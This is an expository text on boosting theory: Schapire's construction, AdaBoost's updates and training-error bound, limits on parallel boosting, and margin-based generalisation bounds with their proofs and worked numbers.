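A boosting algorithm finds the vote that the minimax theorem guarantees by calling a weak learner on a series of weightings of the training examples, choosing each weighting based on the classifiers returned so far.

### Schapire's three classifiers

Kearns's small case showed that a weak learner can leave out the same feature in almost every run if its examples always come from the same source. Schapire's 1990 construction changes the examples between runs. The weak learner produces a first classifier, h₁, from ordinary examples. To choose each example for the second run, a filter tosses a fair coin. On heads it draws from the source until it finds an example that h₁ gets right, and on tails until it finds one that h₁ gets wrong. On the filtered examples h₁ is no better than a coin toss, so the second classifier, h₂, must get its advantage over chance in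 a different way. The weak learner then produces a third classifier, h₃, from examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree. The result is the majority vote of the three, which is the shared answer of h₁ and h₂ where they agree and the answer of h₃ elsewhere.

Suppose each classifier has error ε on its own kind of examples, and let b be the share of the second kind that h₁ and h₂ both get wrong. The examples that h₁ gets wrong make up a share ε of the source but half of the filtered supply, so a share b of the supply corresponds to 2εb of the source. Measured on the source, therefore:

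- h₁ and h₂ are both wrong on 2εb of the points.
- Only h₁ is wrong on ε − 2εb.
- Only h₂ is wrong on 2(1 − ε)(ε − b).

The last two add up to 3ε − 2ε² − 2b, the share on which h₁ and h₂ disagree. The third classifier gets a fraction ε of this wrong, so the error of the vote is

2εb + ε(3ε − 2ε² − 2b) = 3ε² − 2ε³.

The unknown b cancels because when h₂ repeats more of h₁'s mistakes, the two disagree on fewer points and h₃ has fewer chances to err. Three independent voters with error ε would have the same majority error, even though h₁, h₂ and h₃ depend heavily on one another.

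The vote of three is itself a classifier with a lower error, so the construction can treat it as the weak learner's output and repeat. From an error of 0.40, successive levels give 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and 0.002. Six levels use up to 3⁶ = 729 classifiers. While the edge is small, each level multiplies it by about 1.5. Once the error is small, each level reduces it to roughly three times its square. Voters with accuracy 0.51 need 12 levels, and up to 531,441 classifiers, to get the error below 1%.

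If h₁ is rarely wrong, the second filter may also take a long time to find a mistake. Schapire's algorithm therefore estimates the errors of h₁ and h₂ and returns either one if it is already accurate enough. A refined version deliberately adds mistakes to h₁ during training so that the filter never takes too long, but the final vote uses the original h₁.

Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, replaced the nested majority votes with a single majority vote over the smallest possible number of classifiers. His algorithm must be given the edge γ in advance, and it does not benefit when the weak learner's edge is larger.

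### AdaBoost step by step

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, removed both limitations with AdaBoost, short for adaptive boosting, which measures each edge as it goes. Take n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and let D_t(i) be the weight of example i in round t. In the first round every weight is 1/n. Each round has four steps:

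1. The weak learner receives the weighted examples and returns a classifier h_t.
2. The algorithm adds up the weight of the examples that h_t gets wrong. This is the weighted error, ε_t = ½ − γ_t.
3. It gives h_t the voting weight α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t).
4. It multiplies the weight of each example that h_t gets right by exp(−α_t) and of each one that h_t gets wrong by exp(α_t), then divides all of them by their sum, Z_t, so that they again add up to one:

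D_{t+1}(i) = D_t(i) · exp(−α_t yᵢ h_t(xᵢ)) / Z_t.

After T rounds the prediction is the sign of F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x).

The voting weight is half the log-odds weight that is best for independent voters, and halving every weight does not change the vote. Before the division in step 4, the examples that h_t gets right have total weight (1 − ε_t)exp(−α_t) = √(ε_t(1 − ε_t)), and those it gets wrong have total weight ε_t exp(α_t), which is equal. Hence Z_t = 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)), and h_t has accuracy exactly one half under the next weighting. A weak learner whose accuracy is above one half on every weighting therefore cannot return the same classifier twice in a row. Schapire's second filter also reduces the accuracy of h₁ to one half.

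We can work through this by hand with the six points on a line from the previous section. "Always +" misclassifies the middle pair, "+ on the left" the right pair, and "+ on the right" the left pair. Several rules tie for the lowest error in rounds 1 and 2, and the table shows one way to break the ties. Each weight is the total for a pair.

| Round | Left pair | Middle pair | Right pair | Rule chosen | Weighted error | Voting weight |
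|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | always + | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | + on the left | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | + on the right | 1/6 | 0.80 |

After two rounds, the vote follows the second rule, because its weight of 0.55 is more than the first rule's 0.35, and it still misclassifies the right pair. After three rounds, it classifies every pair correctly. The voting weights add up to 1.70, so the margin of the left pair is (0.35 + 0.55 − 0.80)/1.70, or about 0.05 when calculated with unrounded weights. The margins of the middle and right pairs are 0.59 and 0.35.

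The smallest margin is far below the best possible value of 1/3, which the equal vote reaches. The third rule has too much weight because it came last, when the weighting of the examples suited it best. In further rounds, the rules take turns, their weighted errors settle near 0.19, and their total weights even out. The smallest margin is 0.21 after six rounds and 0.31 after thirty, and it tends to 1/3.

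### Why the training error falls

Princeton's *The training error theorem for boosting* gives a proof in three short steps. The first unrolls the weight updates. Each round multiplies the weight of example i by exp(−α_t yᵢ h_t(xᵢ)) and divides it by Z_t, so after T rounds

D_{T+1}(i) = exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) / (n · Z₁Z₂…Z_T).

Now suppose that the vote is wrong on example i. Then yᵢF(xᵢ) is zero or negative, so exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) is at least 1. On all other examples this exponential is still positive. The training error is therefore at most the average of exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) over the n examples. By the first step, that average is Z₁Z₂…Z_T times the sum of the final weights, and the final weights add up to one. Hence

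training error ≤ Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T.

The last step puts in the values of Z_t:

Z_t = 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)) = √(1 − 4γ_t²) ≤ exp(−2γ_t²),

where the inequality holds because 1 + x is never more than eˣ. The choice of α_t in step 3 is the one that makes Z_t as small as possible. If every edge is at least γ, multiplying the factors gives

training error ≤ exp(−2(γ₁² + … + γ_T²)) ≤ exp(−2γ²T).

This is the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for T independent voters, even though each AdaBoost classifier depends on all the earlier ones. Hoeffding's proof uses independence to write the mean of a product as a product of means, and AdaBoost gets the same factorisation by reweighting the examples. Each Z_t is the mean of round t's exponential factor under the current weights, which already include the factors from all earlier rounds. The average of exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) over the training examples therefore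 equals the product of the Z_t exactly, however the classifiers' mistakes overlap.

The training error is a multiple of 1/n, so it must be zero once the bound is below 1/n. This happens when T exceeds ln n/(2γ²), which is also the number of classifiers needed when drawing at random from the best vote. With an edge of 0.01, boosting takes at most about 23,000 rounds to reach a training error of 1%, while Schapire's recursion takes half a million classifiers.

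The bound is often loose. In the six-point run, the factors 0.943, 0.866 and 0.745 multiply to 0.61, but the training error after three rounds is zero.

### Extending the proof to margins

Schapire and colleagues extended this proof from mistakes to small margins. The margin of example i is yᵢF(xᵢ)/A, where A is the sum of the voting weights. If it is at most θ, then θA − yᵢF(xᵢ) is not negative, and exp(θA − yᵢF(xᵢ)) is at least 1. Averaging over the examples as before gives

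share of examples with margin at most θ ≤ exp(θA) · Z₁ · … · Z_T.

Since exp(θα_t) is the odds (1 − ε_t)/ε_t raised to the power θ/2, each round contributes the factor

2√(ε_t^(1−θ) · (1 − ε_t)^(1+θ)).

At θ = 0 this factor equals Z_t. For a positive θ it is larger, because a vote with large weights needs a larger lead to reach the same margin. If all edges are at least γ and γ is small, the factor is at most about exp(−2γ(γ − θ)), so for every θ below γ, the share of examples with margins up to θ falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

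Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, works out the case θ = γ/2, where the factor is always below exp(−γ²). After ln(n)/γ² rounds the bound is less than 1/n, so every training example has a margin above γ/2. Guaranteeing zero training error takes half as many rounds. With an edge of 0.01 and a million examples, it takes about 138,000 rounds to give every example a margin above 0.005.

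As the target θ approaches γ, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/(γ − θ). The best vote has a smallest margin of at least 2γ, so this argument guarantees only about half of what is possible. Schapire and colleagues note that a slightly different algorithm can get arbitrarily close to 2γ if γ is known in advance. AdaBoost can also exceed its guarantee. On the six points, where γ is 1/6, the theorem guarantees a margin above 1/12 after 65 rounds, but the run above reached 0.21 after six.

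### When the edge shrinks

The bound depends on the sum of the squared edges, so one round with an edge of 0.1 counts as much as a hundred rounds with an edge of 0.01, and a few lucky rounds help a great deal. Freund and Schapire, however, expected the weighted error to rise in practice as the weights move further from the original ones.

How fast the edge falls then decides whether the bound still reaches zero. Suppose the first edge is 0.3.

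| Edge in round t | Bound on the training error after 1,000 rounds | Limit of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | below one in a billion | 0 |
| 0.3/√t | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.3/t | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the second row, the sum of squares grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the bound falls only in inverse proportion to a small power of that number. In the third row, the sum converges, so further rounds barely improve the bound.

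If the weak-learning condition holds on the training examples and the learner always finds a good enough classifier, the edge cannot fall below γ. If the edge tends to zero even with a thorough learner, the condition fails for every positive γ. This happens when the data include the seventh example from the previous section, which all three rules get wrong. Starting from equal weights on the seven examples, the best edges in the first five rounds are 0.071, 0.083, 0.086, 0.015 and 0.003. The example weights approach the weighting under which no rule beats chance, with one quarter on each pair and one quarter on the seventh example. The three rules' total voting weights all approach 0.173, so AdaBoost converges to the equal vote. The bound on training error levels off at 0.96, although the true error is 1/7.

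Schapire and colleagues observed in 1998 that the weighted error tends to rise in practice, possibly to one half. At the time, nobody had characterised the conditions under which it rises slowly enough for the margin bound to remain useful.

### The cost in rounds

Bagging can train all its voters at the same time on different machines. Each AdaBoost round has to wait for the previous one, because its weights depend on the last classifier's mistakes. With an edge of 0.01, that means tens of thousands of training runs in sequence.

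Some of this work is unavoidable for a method that must handle every problem. Freund proved in 1995 that for any boosting algorithm there is a case where it needs at least c·ln(1/δ)/γ² calls to the weak learner, for some constant c, to reach an error of δ. AdaBoost matches this bound up to the constant. But the bound applies to the total number of calls, which could in principle run in parallel.

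In *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, Karbasi and Larsen (2023) describe a booster by two numbers: p, the number of rounds, and t, the number of weightings it may send to the weak learner in parallel each round. AdaBoost has t = 1 and p of order ln(n)/γ². They show that a booster with far fewer than ln(n)/γ rounds must make exponentially many calls per round to match AdaBoost's guarantee on new examples.

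The proof constructs a weak learner that reveals as little as possible about the true labels, which are random. Each round has its own hidden set of points, a random share 1 − 2γ of the previous round's set. That round's classifiers are correct on points outside the hidden set and guess on points inside it, so under any weighting that is well spread out their accuracy is about 2γ + (1 − 2γ)/2 = ½ + γ. The booster cannot concentrate its weights on the hidden set because it has no information yet about which points are in it. After 100 rounds with an edge of γ = 0.01, about 13% of the points are still hidden, and the booster can only guess the labels of those that are not training examples. To handle weightings concentrated on a few points, the construction also includes some purely random classifiers, one of which is likely to fit those points by chance.

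This left open whether a booster could get from 1/γ² rounds down towards 1/γ. *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (Lyu, Wu and Yang, 2024) showed that any booster that reaches 99% accuracy in fewer than about 1/γ² rounds must make a number of calls to the weak learner that is exponential in d, the VC dimension of the base classifiers. In the paper's construction, the weak learner tosses a coin for every point in every round and gives the correct label with probability ½ + γ. One toss carries only about γ² bits of information about the label, so reliable answers take about 1/γ² rounds, for the same reason that a majority vote needs about that many independent voters.

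In 2013, Long and Servedio proved an earlier, stronger bound for a narrower class of boosters, those that set an example's weight only from its label and the earlier classifiers' predictions on it. These boosters need order 1/γ² rounds no matter how many calls each round contains. The bound doesn't cover boosters that also use random resamples.

Lyu and colleagues use such resamples to reduce the number of rounds by making more calls to the weak learner. In each round, their algorithm draws many small samples from the current weighting and trains a classifier on each in parallel. It then takes R ordinary boosting steps using only classifiers from this pool, which requires predictions but no further training. The method works as long as at least one sample still represents the weighting at each later step. The weighting drifts from its starting point exponentially fast, so a larger R needs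 a much larger pool.

*Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2024) improved the analysis and proved a nearly matching lower bound. The table omits constants in the exponents and minor factors.

| Algorithm | Rounds | Calls per round |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | ln(n)/γ² | 1 |
| Karbasi and Larsen | 1 | exp(d ln(n)/γ²) |
| Lyu and colleagues | ln(n)/(γ²R) | exp(dR²) |
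| da Cunha and colleagues | ln(n)/(γ²R) | exp(dR) |

In the last row, the number of rounds times the logarithm of the calls per round is always about d ln(n)/γ², so halving the rounds squares the calls needed per round. The lower limit does not apply when the number of rounds is exponential in d or the number of calls per round is doubly exponential in d, so it rules out little when d is small.

These limits apply to boosters that use no information about the problem except that the weak learner works. Freund's hard case is a single function with random labels, and a more structured problem may need fewer calls to the weak learner. When the base classifiers have constant VC dimension, an algorithm by Alon and colleagues reaches 99% accuracy with about 1/γ calls, but its running time is exponential in 1/γ.

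Prairie and Tan (2026), in *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes*, amplify the edge by changing the rule to be learned instead of reweighting the examples. They group the examples k at a time, with k of order ln(1/γ), and label each group with the product of its members' labels. A slight edge on groups can then come from a much larger one on single points. If a classifier has error e on single points, the product of its k predictions is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2e)^k, so at k = 10 an accuracy of 0.51 on groups corresponds to about 0.84 on points. The weak learner may return something other than such a product, so Prairie and Tan treat its predictions as a corrupted message in an error-correcting code and decode them into a short list of candidate classifiers for single points. With high probability one of these is accurate, and a test on extra examples identifies it.

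Ordinary boosting over the resulting strong classifiers then reaches error δ with about ln(1/δ) calls to the weak learner, independent of γ. Each call uses inputs k times as large. The method also requires the class of target rules to contain these products for larger inputs.

If all points are equally likely, a variant with groups of size on the order of ln(1/γ)/δ, where δ is the target error, needs one call to a weak learner that works only for that distribution. This does not contradict Kearns and Valiant's result that monotone functions are weakly but not strongly learnable in that setting, because a product of monotone functions is generally not monotone.

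## Why large margins on the training data limit the error on new data

AdaBoost can reduce the training error to zero, but the resulting vote may still make many mistakes on new examples. In experiments, the error on new examples often keeps falling long after the training error reaches zero. In 1998, Schapire and colleagues attributed this to the margins of the training examples and proved a generalisation bound that depends on the margins but not on the number of voters.

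### The letter experiment

Their main example is a dataset of 20,000 images of capital letters, which its creator made by randomly distorting letters from 20 fonts. Sixteen numbers, such as edge counts, describe each image, and the task is to name the letter. Schapire and colleagues trained on 16,000 images and tested on the other 4,000. Their base learner was C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees. The test errors in the first section, 13.8% for a single tree and 6.6% for 1,000 bagged trees, come from these data. A vote over 1,000 trees built by AdaBoost had a test error of 3.1%.

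The boosted vote made no mistakes on the training images after five trees. AdaBoost can continue past this point because each tree still misclassifies some images, and the algorithm keeps reweighting them. The test error was 8.4% with five trees and kept falling as more were added, although the training error was already zero. The final vote contained more than two million tree nodes.

The margins did change. With 26 letters, an example's margin is the weight of the votes for the correct letter minus the largest weight for any wrong letter. Schapire and Zheng (2008) list the figures for the boosted vote in *COS 511*, lecture notes from Schapire's course at Princeton.

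| Trees in the vote | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Test error | 8.4% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Training examples with margin at most 0.5 | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest margin | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

After five trees, moving just over 7% of the voting weight from the correct letter to the wrong letter with the most weight would have overturned the narrowest correct answer. After 100 trees, it would have taken more than 26%. Most of the improvement in the margins and the test error came between 5 and 100 trees, and neither changed much afterwards.

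Bagging also produces large margins. On the letters dataset and two others, as many as half of the training examples had a margin of 1 after 1,000 rounds of bagging, meaning that every tree classified them correctly. With boosting, even the largest margins were well below 1, but far fewer examples had margins near zero. Boosting concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins, and the trees that classify those correctly misclassify some of the easy ones.

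### What counting the voters predicts

The usual theory compares the number of examples with the richness of the class that the classifier comes from. Schapire and Zheng apply it to votes over T classifiers from a finite class H with |H| members. Suppose first that the T classifiers are fixed and only their weights can vary. Each example then becomes a list of T predictions, which is a point in T-dimensional space, and the vote divides that space with a flat surface through the origin. Such surfaces have VC dimension T, so on n examples they produce at most (en/T)^T different labellings. There are at most |H|^T ways to choose the classifiers. Multiplying the two numbers and taking the logarithm leads to a bound of the form

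generalisation error ≤ training error + c · √((T ln|H| + T ln(n/T) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for some constant c. For a million base classifiers, 16,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.08 with five voters and 1.02 with 1,000.

For infinite classes the VC dimension of the vote gives the same picture. Mohri quotes Freund and Schapire's result that votes over T classifiers from a class of VC dimension d have VC dimension at most

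2(d + 1)(T + 1) log₂((T + 1)e).

For stumps on one feature, this limit is 145 with five voters and about 68,500 with 1,000.

By this reasoning, the vote over five trees should have been the safer choice, since it fits the training data just as well and is 200 times smaller. *Explaining AdaBoost* (Schapire, 2013) gives a heart-disease dataset on which more rounds of boosting did eventually raise the test error. But by the counting argument, test error should rise this way on every dataset. The letter experiment shows that the number of voters is a poor measure of how much a vote can overfit. It does not contradict the bound, because an upper limit can grow while the error under it falls.

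### The theorem

Take two classes, a finite class H of base classifiers, and n training examples drawn independently from one source. Schapire and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every weighted vote over H and every θ > 0 satisfy

generalisation error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + c · √((ln n · ln|H| / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n),

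where c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. For a fixed δ, the extra term is of order √(ln n · ln|H| / (θ²n)).

The bound does not depend on the number of voters T, so a vote over a million classifiers gets the same guarantee as a vote over ten if their margin distributions are the same. The theorem covers every vote, whichever algorithm built it, including one whose weights somebody chose by hand after looking at the training data. It also holds for all θ at once, so θ can be chosen after seeing the data. A larger θ makes the extra term smaller but usually counts more training examples in the first term.

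In the letter experiment, at θ = 0.5, the first term fell from 7.7% at round 5 to zero at round 100. The extra term stayed the same, because n, θ and the class of trees had not changed. The bound therefore fell by 7.7 percentage points while the test error fell by 5.1. (For k classes the theorem needs ln(nk) in place of ln n, which for these data raises the extra term by about 16%.)

The bound depends on the class H only through the logarithm of its size, which is roughly the length of a description of one base classifier. Squaring the number of classifiers in H therefore multiplies the extra term by only about 1.4. The complexity of the base classifiers still matters, so comparing margins alone can mislead when one vote uses larger trees than another. Schapire and colleagues also boosted decision stumps but could not reach large margins. They presumed that this did little harm, because stumps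 are so much simpler than full trees.

Earlier work had used margins in this way. Vapnik had used a different kind of margin, measured by Euclidean distance, for the classifiers now known as support vector machines. Bartlett's related bound for neural networks with small weights implies a slightly weaker form of the 1998 theorem. Schapire and colleagues gave a simpler and more direct proof.

### A perfect fit with tiny margins

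A bound that depended only on the training error and the complexity of a single voter would be false. Schapire and colleagues show this with a class that contains the two constant classifiers and every classifier that gives one label to a single point and the opposite label to all other points. The class is so simple that, for any four points, no classifier in it labels two of them +1 and the other two −1.

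A plain vote over 2n classifiers can label any n distinct training points correctly, whatever their labels are. One classifier per point predicts that point's label there and the opposite label everywhere else. The rest are constant, with one +1 classifier for each positive example and one −1 classifier for each negative example. On a positive training point, the classifiers of the other positive points vote −1 and those of the negative points vote +1. Together with the constant classifiers, these votes sum to +1, and the point's own classifier adds another +1, so the total is +2. On a negative training point, the total is −2 by symmetry. On any point outside the training set, the votes sum to zero, so the vote gives no answer.

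Every training example has margin 2/(2n) = 1/n. The first term of the bound is zero only if θ is below 1/n, which makes 1/θ² greater than n² and the extra term far greater than 1. The theorem therefore correctly gives no guarantee for this vote.

### The proof

The proof replaces the full vote with a vote among a small sample of the classifiers. There are few enough of these small votes to bound the error of all of them at once, and a large margin ensures that the small vote and the full vote agree. Schapire and Zheng compare the small vote to a survey, which predicts the winner of an election well unless the result is close. Schapire and Katuna (2008) and Schapire and Dong (2006) write out the steps in other notes from the same course, *COS 511*.

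Let f be any weighted vote over classifiers h₁, …, h_T, with weights w₁, …, w_T that add up to one. Draw N classifiers independently with replacement, choosing h_t with probability w_t each time, and let the small vote g be the plain average of their predictions. At a fixed point x, each drawn classifier predicts +1 or −1, and its mean prediction is w₁h₁(x) + … + w_T h_T(x) = f(x), so the mean of g(x) is also f(x).

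**Bounding the gap at one point.** Hoeffding's inequality, applied to N independent quantities that lie between −1 and +1, limits how far g(x) strays from f(x). The margin under g exceeds the margin under f by θ/2 or more with probability at most

exp(−Nθ²/8),

and the same limit applies to its falling short by θ/2 or more. For example, suppose a point has a margin of 0.5, so 75% of the weight is on correct classifiers. For a small vote of 106 classifiers, the chance of a margin of 0.25 or less is at most 3.6%. The exact chance is about 0.3%.

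This limit follows from the random draw alone, like the earlier one for voters drawn from a large pool, so it needs no assumption about the source of the examples or about how the voters' mistakes are related. If all the voters made exactly the same mistakes, g would equal f. The drawn votes concentrate only around f(x), which may be wrong, but the learner can measure whether f is right on the training examples, and by how much.

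Since the limit on the gap holds at every point, it also holds on average over any set of points. The proof uses it twice, once for new examples and once for the training examples. Below, P_new is the probability for a new example and P_train is the share of the training examples. Both also average over the draw of g.

**From the full vote to the small one.** If f is wrong on a new example, then y·f(x) ≤ 0. Either y·g(x) is at most θ/2, or it exceeds y·f(x) by more than θ/2, which is unlikely. Hence

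P_new(y·f ≤ 0) ≤ P_new(y·g ≤ θ/2) + exp(−Nθ²/8).

Suppose a small vote g is chosen before anyone sees the training data, and the n training examples are independent draws from one source. The share of them with y·g(x) ≤ θ/2 is then an average of n independent quantities, each 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a new example from the same source has y·g(x) ≤ θ/2 exceeds this share by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²).

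The learner picks f after seeing the data, however, so the comparison has to hold for every g that could arise, and there are at most |H|^N of these. Since y·g(x) is always a whole number divided by N, at most N + 1 values of the threshold θ/2 make a difference. By the union bound, the chance that the comparison fails for at least one g and threshold is at most the sum of the chances for each pair, which is at most (N + 1)|H|^N exp(−2nε²).

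The best N will depend on θ, so the result also has to hold for every N. Schapire and colleagues allow a failure probability of δ/(N(N + 1)) for each N, and these add up to δ. Solving for ε gives

ε_N = √(ln(N(N + 1)²|H|^N / δ) / (2n)).

**Back to the full vote.** Suppose y·g(x) is at most θ/2 on a training example. Then either y·f(x) is at most θ, or g has fallen short of f by more than θ/2. This adds the same small probability again, and the three steps together give

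P_new(y·f ≤ 0) ≤ P_train(y·f ≤ θ) + 2exp(−Nθ²/8) + ε_N.

**Choosing N.** A larger N makes the small vote a better copy of the full one, so the exponential term shrinks. But it also makes the small votes more numerous, so ε_N grows, roughly in proportion to √N. Schapire and colleagues balance the two with

N = (4/θ²) · ln(n / ln|H|), rounded up.

The exponential term is then at most 2√(ln|H|/n), and ε_N is approximately √(2 ln n · ln|H| / (θ²n)). Since ε_N is the larger of the two, it determines the form of the theorem's bound.

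T drops out because N depends on the margin, the number of examples and the size of the class, but not on the size of the full vote. For a class of a million base classifiers and θ = 0.5, N is 106 with 10,000 examples and 180 with a million. For θ = 0.05, N would be a hundred times larger. If most margins are above 0.5, a vote over 1,000 or even a billion classifiers behaves almost like a vote over one or two hundred. This smaller vote is used only in the proof.

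### Infinite classes

The union bound over |H|^N small votes fails if the class is infinite, as it is for stumps whose thresholds can be any real number. Schapire and colleagues therefore count labellings instead of classifiers. As in the argument for the γ-VC dimension, votes over N classifiers from a class of VC dimension d behave in at most (en/d)^(dN) different ways on n points. In effect, d ln(en/d) takes the place of ln|H|. The rest of the proof is unchanged, apart from a version of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem that replaces the simple union bound, and the result is

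generalisation error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + c · √((d ln²(n/d) / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / n),

provided that n ≥ d ≥ 1. One of the two logarithms comes from the number of labellings and the other from the choice of N. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, note that the later margin bounds for finite classes also carry over to infinite ones, with a term of about d ln n in place of the one for the size of the class.

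The guarantee is weaker for a class of VC dimension 2, such as stumps on one feature, than for a finite class of a million classifiers. With θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the extra terms in the explicit formula from the proof add up to 0.54 for the stumps with 10,000 examples, 0.21 with 100,000 and 0.08 with a million. The explicit formula for finite classes gives 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04 for the million classifiers.

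### How large the bound is

For finite classes, the leading part of the extra term, √(2 ln n · ln|H| / (θ²n)), approximates the whole term well. The table gives the value of this leading part for a million base classifiers. An entry above 1 means the bound is useless, because no error rate can exceed 1.

| Training examples | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.125 | θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 3.19 |
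| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Halving the margin doubles the bound's extra term, and bringing the term back down takes somewhat more than four times as many examples. Even if all 10,000 examples in a training set have margins above 0.5, the bound guarantees only that the error on new data is below about a third.

The bound is much looser for the letter experiment, because its trees come from a far larger class. The 1,000 trees have over two million nodes, so a typical tree has about 1,000 splits. Each feature is a whole number from 0 to 15, so there are 16 × 15 = 240 possible tests at every split. The tests for one tree can be chosen in 240^1000 ways, a number whose logarithm is about 5,500, compared with 13.8 for a million classifiers. With 16,000 examples and θ = 0.5, the extra term is then about 5, while the measured test error was 3.1%.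 This count is crude, since many different trees classify the images identically, but a more careful one would not bring the bound close to the test error. The extra term shrinks only with the square root of the logarithm, and even a class of a million trees would give 0.26.

When voters are barely better than chance, the theorem needs an enormous sample to guarantee a low error. If every weighted error in AdaBoost is at most ½ − γ, all training margins exceed γ/2 after enough rounds, as the previous section showed, so setting θ = γ/2 makes the bound's first term zero. For an edge of 0.01 and a million base classifiers, the extra term falls to 0.1 only with about 2.4 billion examples. Schapire and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that boosting can fail either because there are too few examples for the complexity of the base classifiers or because the weighted errors rise towards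 one half too quickly. They add that boosting often succeeds where neither theorem gives a guarantee.

They say that their bounds for finite classes become meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples, that those for infinite classes are looser still, and that AdaBoost does much better in practice than either predicts. They claim only a qualitative explanation of the learning curves. Schapire and Dong likewise say in the lecture notes that the theorem means little unless n is very large, but that it does predict that boosting will not overfit. Breiman was harsher, and Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory in Explaining the Performance*, quote him as saying that such bounds are "greater than one in all practical cases". In some of his experiments, larger margins came with a higher test error.

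A loose bound may be based on the right quantity, but its looseness leaves room for other explanations. When the bound is 5 and the actual error is 0.03, something other than the margins could account for nearly all of the difference in error between two votes. Schapire and colleagues doubted that any general theory could predict test errors accurately, because real data and real base learners have structure that a theory covering every case has to ignore. They left open whether the margin distribution allows a better bound and whether some other statistic of the training data would work better.

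The bound is loose partly because its proof discards two helpful terms, one when it passes between the full vote and the small one on new examples, and the other when it does so on the training examples. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) point this out in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* and, by keeping both terms, obtain the best possible bound for finite classes, up to a constant factor.

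## The best possible margin bounds and the number of examples a vote needs

The extra term in the 1998 margin bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. In later theorems it shrinks faster, and theorists have proved that the newest bounds are the best possible for some kinds of vote, apart from constant factors.

Let τ be the share of training examples with margin at most θ. For a finite class H of base classifiers and n examples, let

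A = ln|H| / (θ²n).

The 1998 theorem then bounds the generalisation error by τ + c√(A ln n). In every formula, c is some constant that does not depend on the problem. Most of the formulas also leave out a term of order ln(1/δ)/n, which accounts for the failure probability δ.

### When every training margin is large

Breiman improved the bound in 1999 for votes whose training margins are all at least θ, so that τ is zero:

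generalisation error ≤ c · A ln n.

Apart from constants, if A ln n is 0.01, the 1998 bound gives 0.1 and Breiman's gives 0.01.

The gain comes from having no failures among the examples. A rule with error ε makes no mistakes on n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). For M rules fixed in advance, the chance that some rule with error above ε makes no mistakes is at most M·exp(−εn). This is small once ε is somewhat larger than ln M/n. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for error rates near one half, so it gives only √(ln M/(2n)). In the margin proof, the rules are the small votes over N classifiers, so M is at most |H|^N. Since N is of order ln n/θ², ln M/n is of order A ln n.

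However, Breiman's constants are large. Gao and Zhou (2010) state his theorem with its constants and prove a sharper one in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*. The table gives the guaranteed error for a million base classifiers when all training margins are above 0.5 and δ = 0.01.

| Training examples | 1998 bound | Breiman | Gao and Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
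| 1,000,000 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Breiman's bound overtakes the 1998 bound only at about a million examples.

### When a few margins are small

One odd example can pull the smallest margin close to zero, and Breiman's bound is then useless. The bound by Gao and Zhou, whose final version appeared in 2013, tolerates such examples:

generalisation error ≤ τ + c · (√(τ A ln n) + A ln n).

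Gao and Zhou's bound has the same form as Breiman's when τ = 0 and the same form as the 1998 bound when τ is large. The middle term contains τ because the frequency of a rare event varies less from sample to sample. If an event has probability τ, its frequency in a sample of n examples typically varies by about √(τ/n), which is far less than 1/√n when τ is small. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance, so Gao and Zhou use a Bernstein-type inequality, which does.

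Suppose 99.9% of a million training examples have margins above 0.5 and the smallest margin is 0.05. With the same class and δ as in the table, the 1998 bound is 0.044 and Gao and Zhou's is 0.021. Breiman's exceeds 3 because it uses the smallest margin.

When τ is large, an earlier result is better. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2008), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, a paper first published in 2002, removed the logarithm of n from the 1998 bound, which becomes

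generalisation error ≤ τ + c√A.

They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit noise. If each of the n examples is labeled +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, the complexity is the expected value of the highest average product between the labels and any one classifier's predictions. For a finite class H, it is of order √(ln|H|/n). A weighted vote's average product is the weighted average of its members' products, so it can't exceed that of the best single classifier, and combining classifiers doesn't increase the complexity.

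The rest of the proof uses a ramp, a function of the margin that equals 1 for margins up to 0 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at θ. The ramp's average over new examples is at least the generalisation error, and its average over the training examples is at most τ. The two averages differ by at most about the ramp's slope, 1/θ, times a multiple of the Rademacher complexity, which is of order √A in total.

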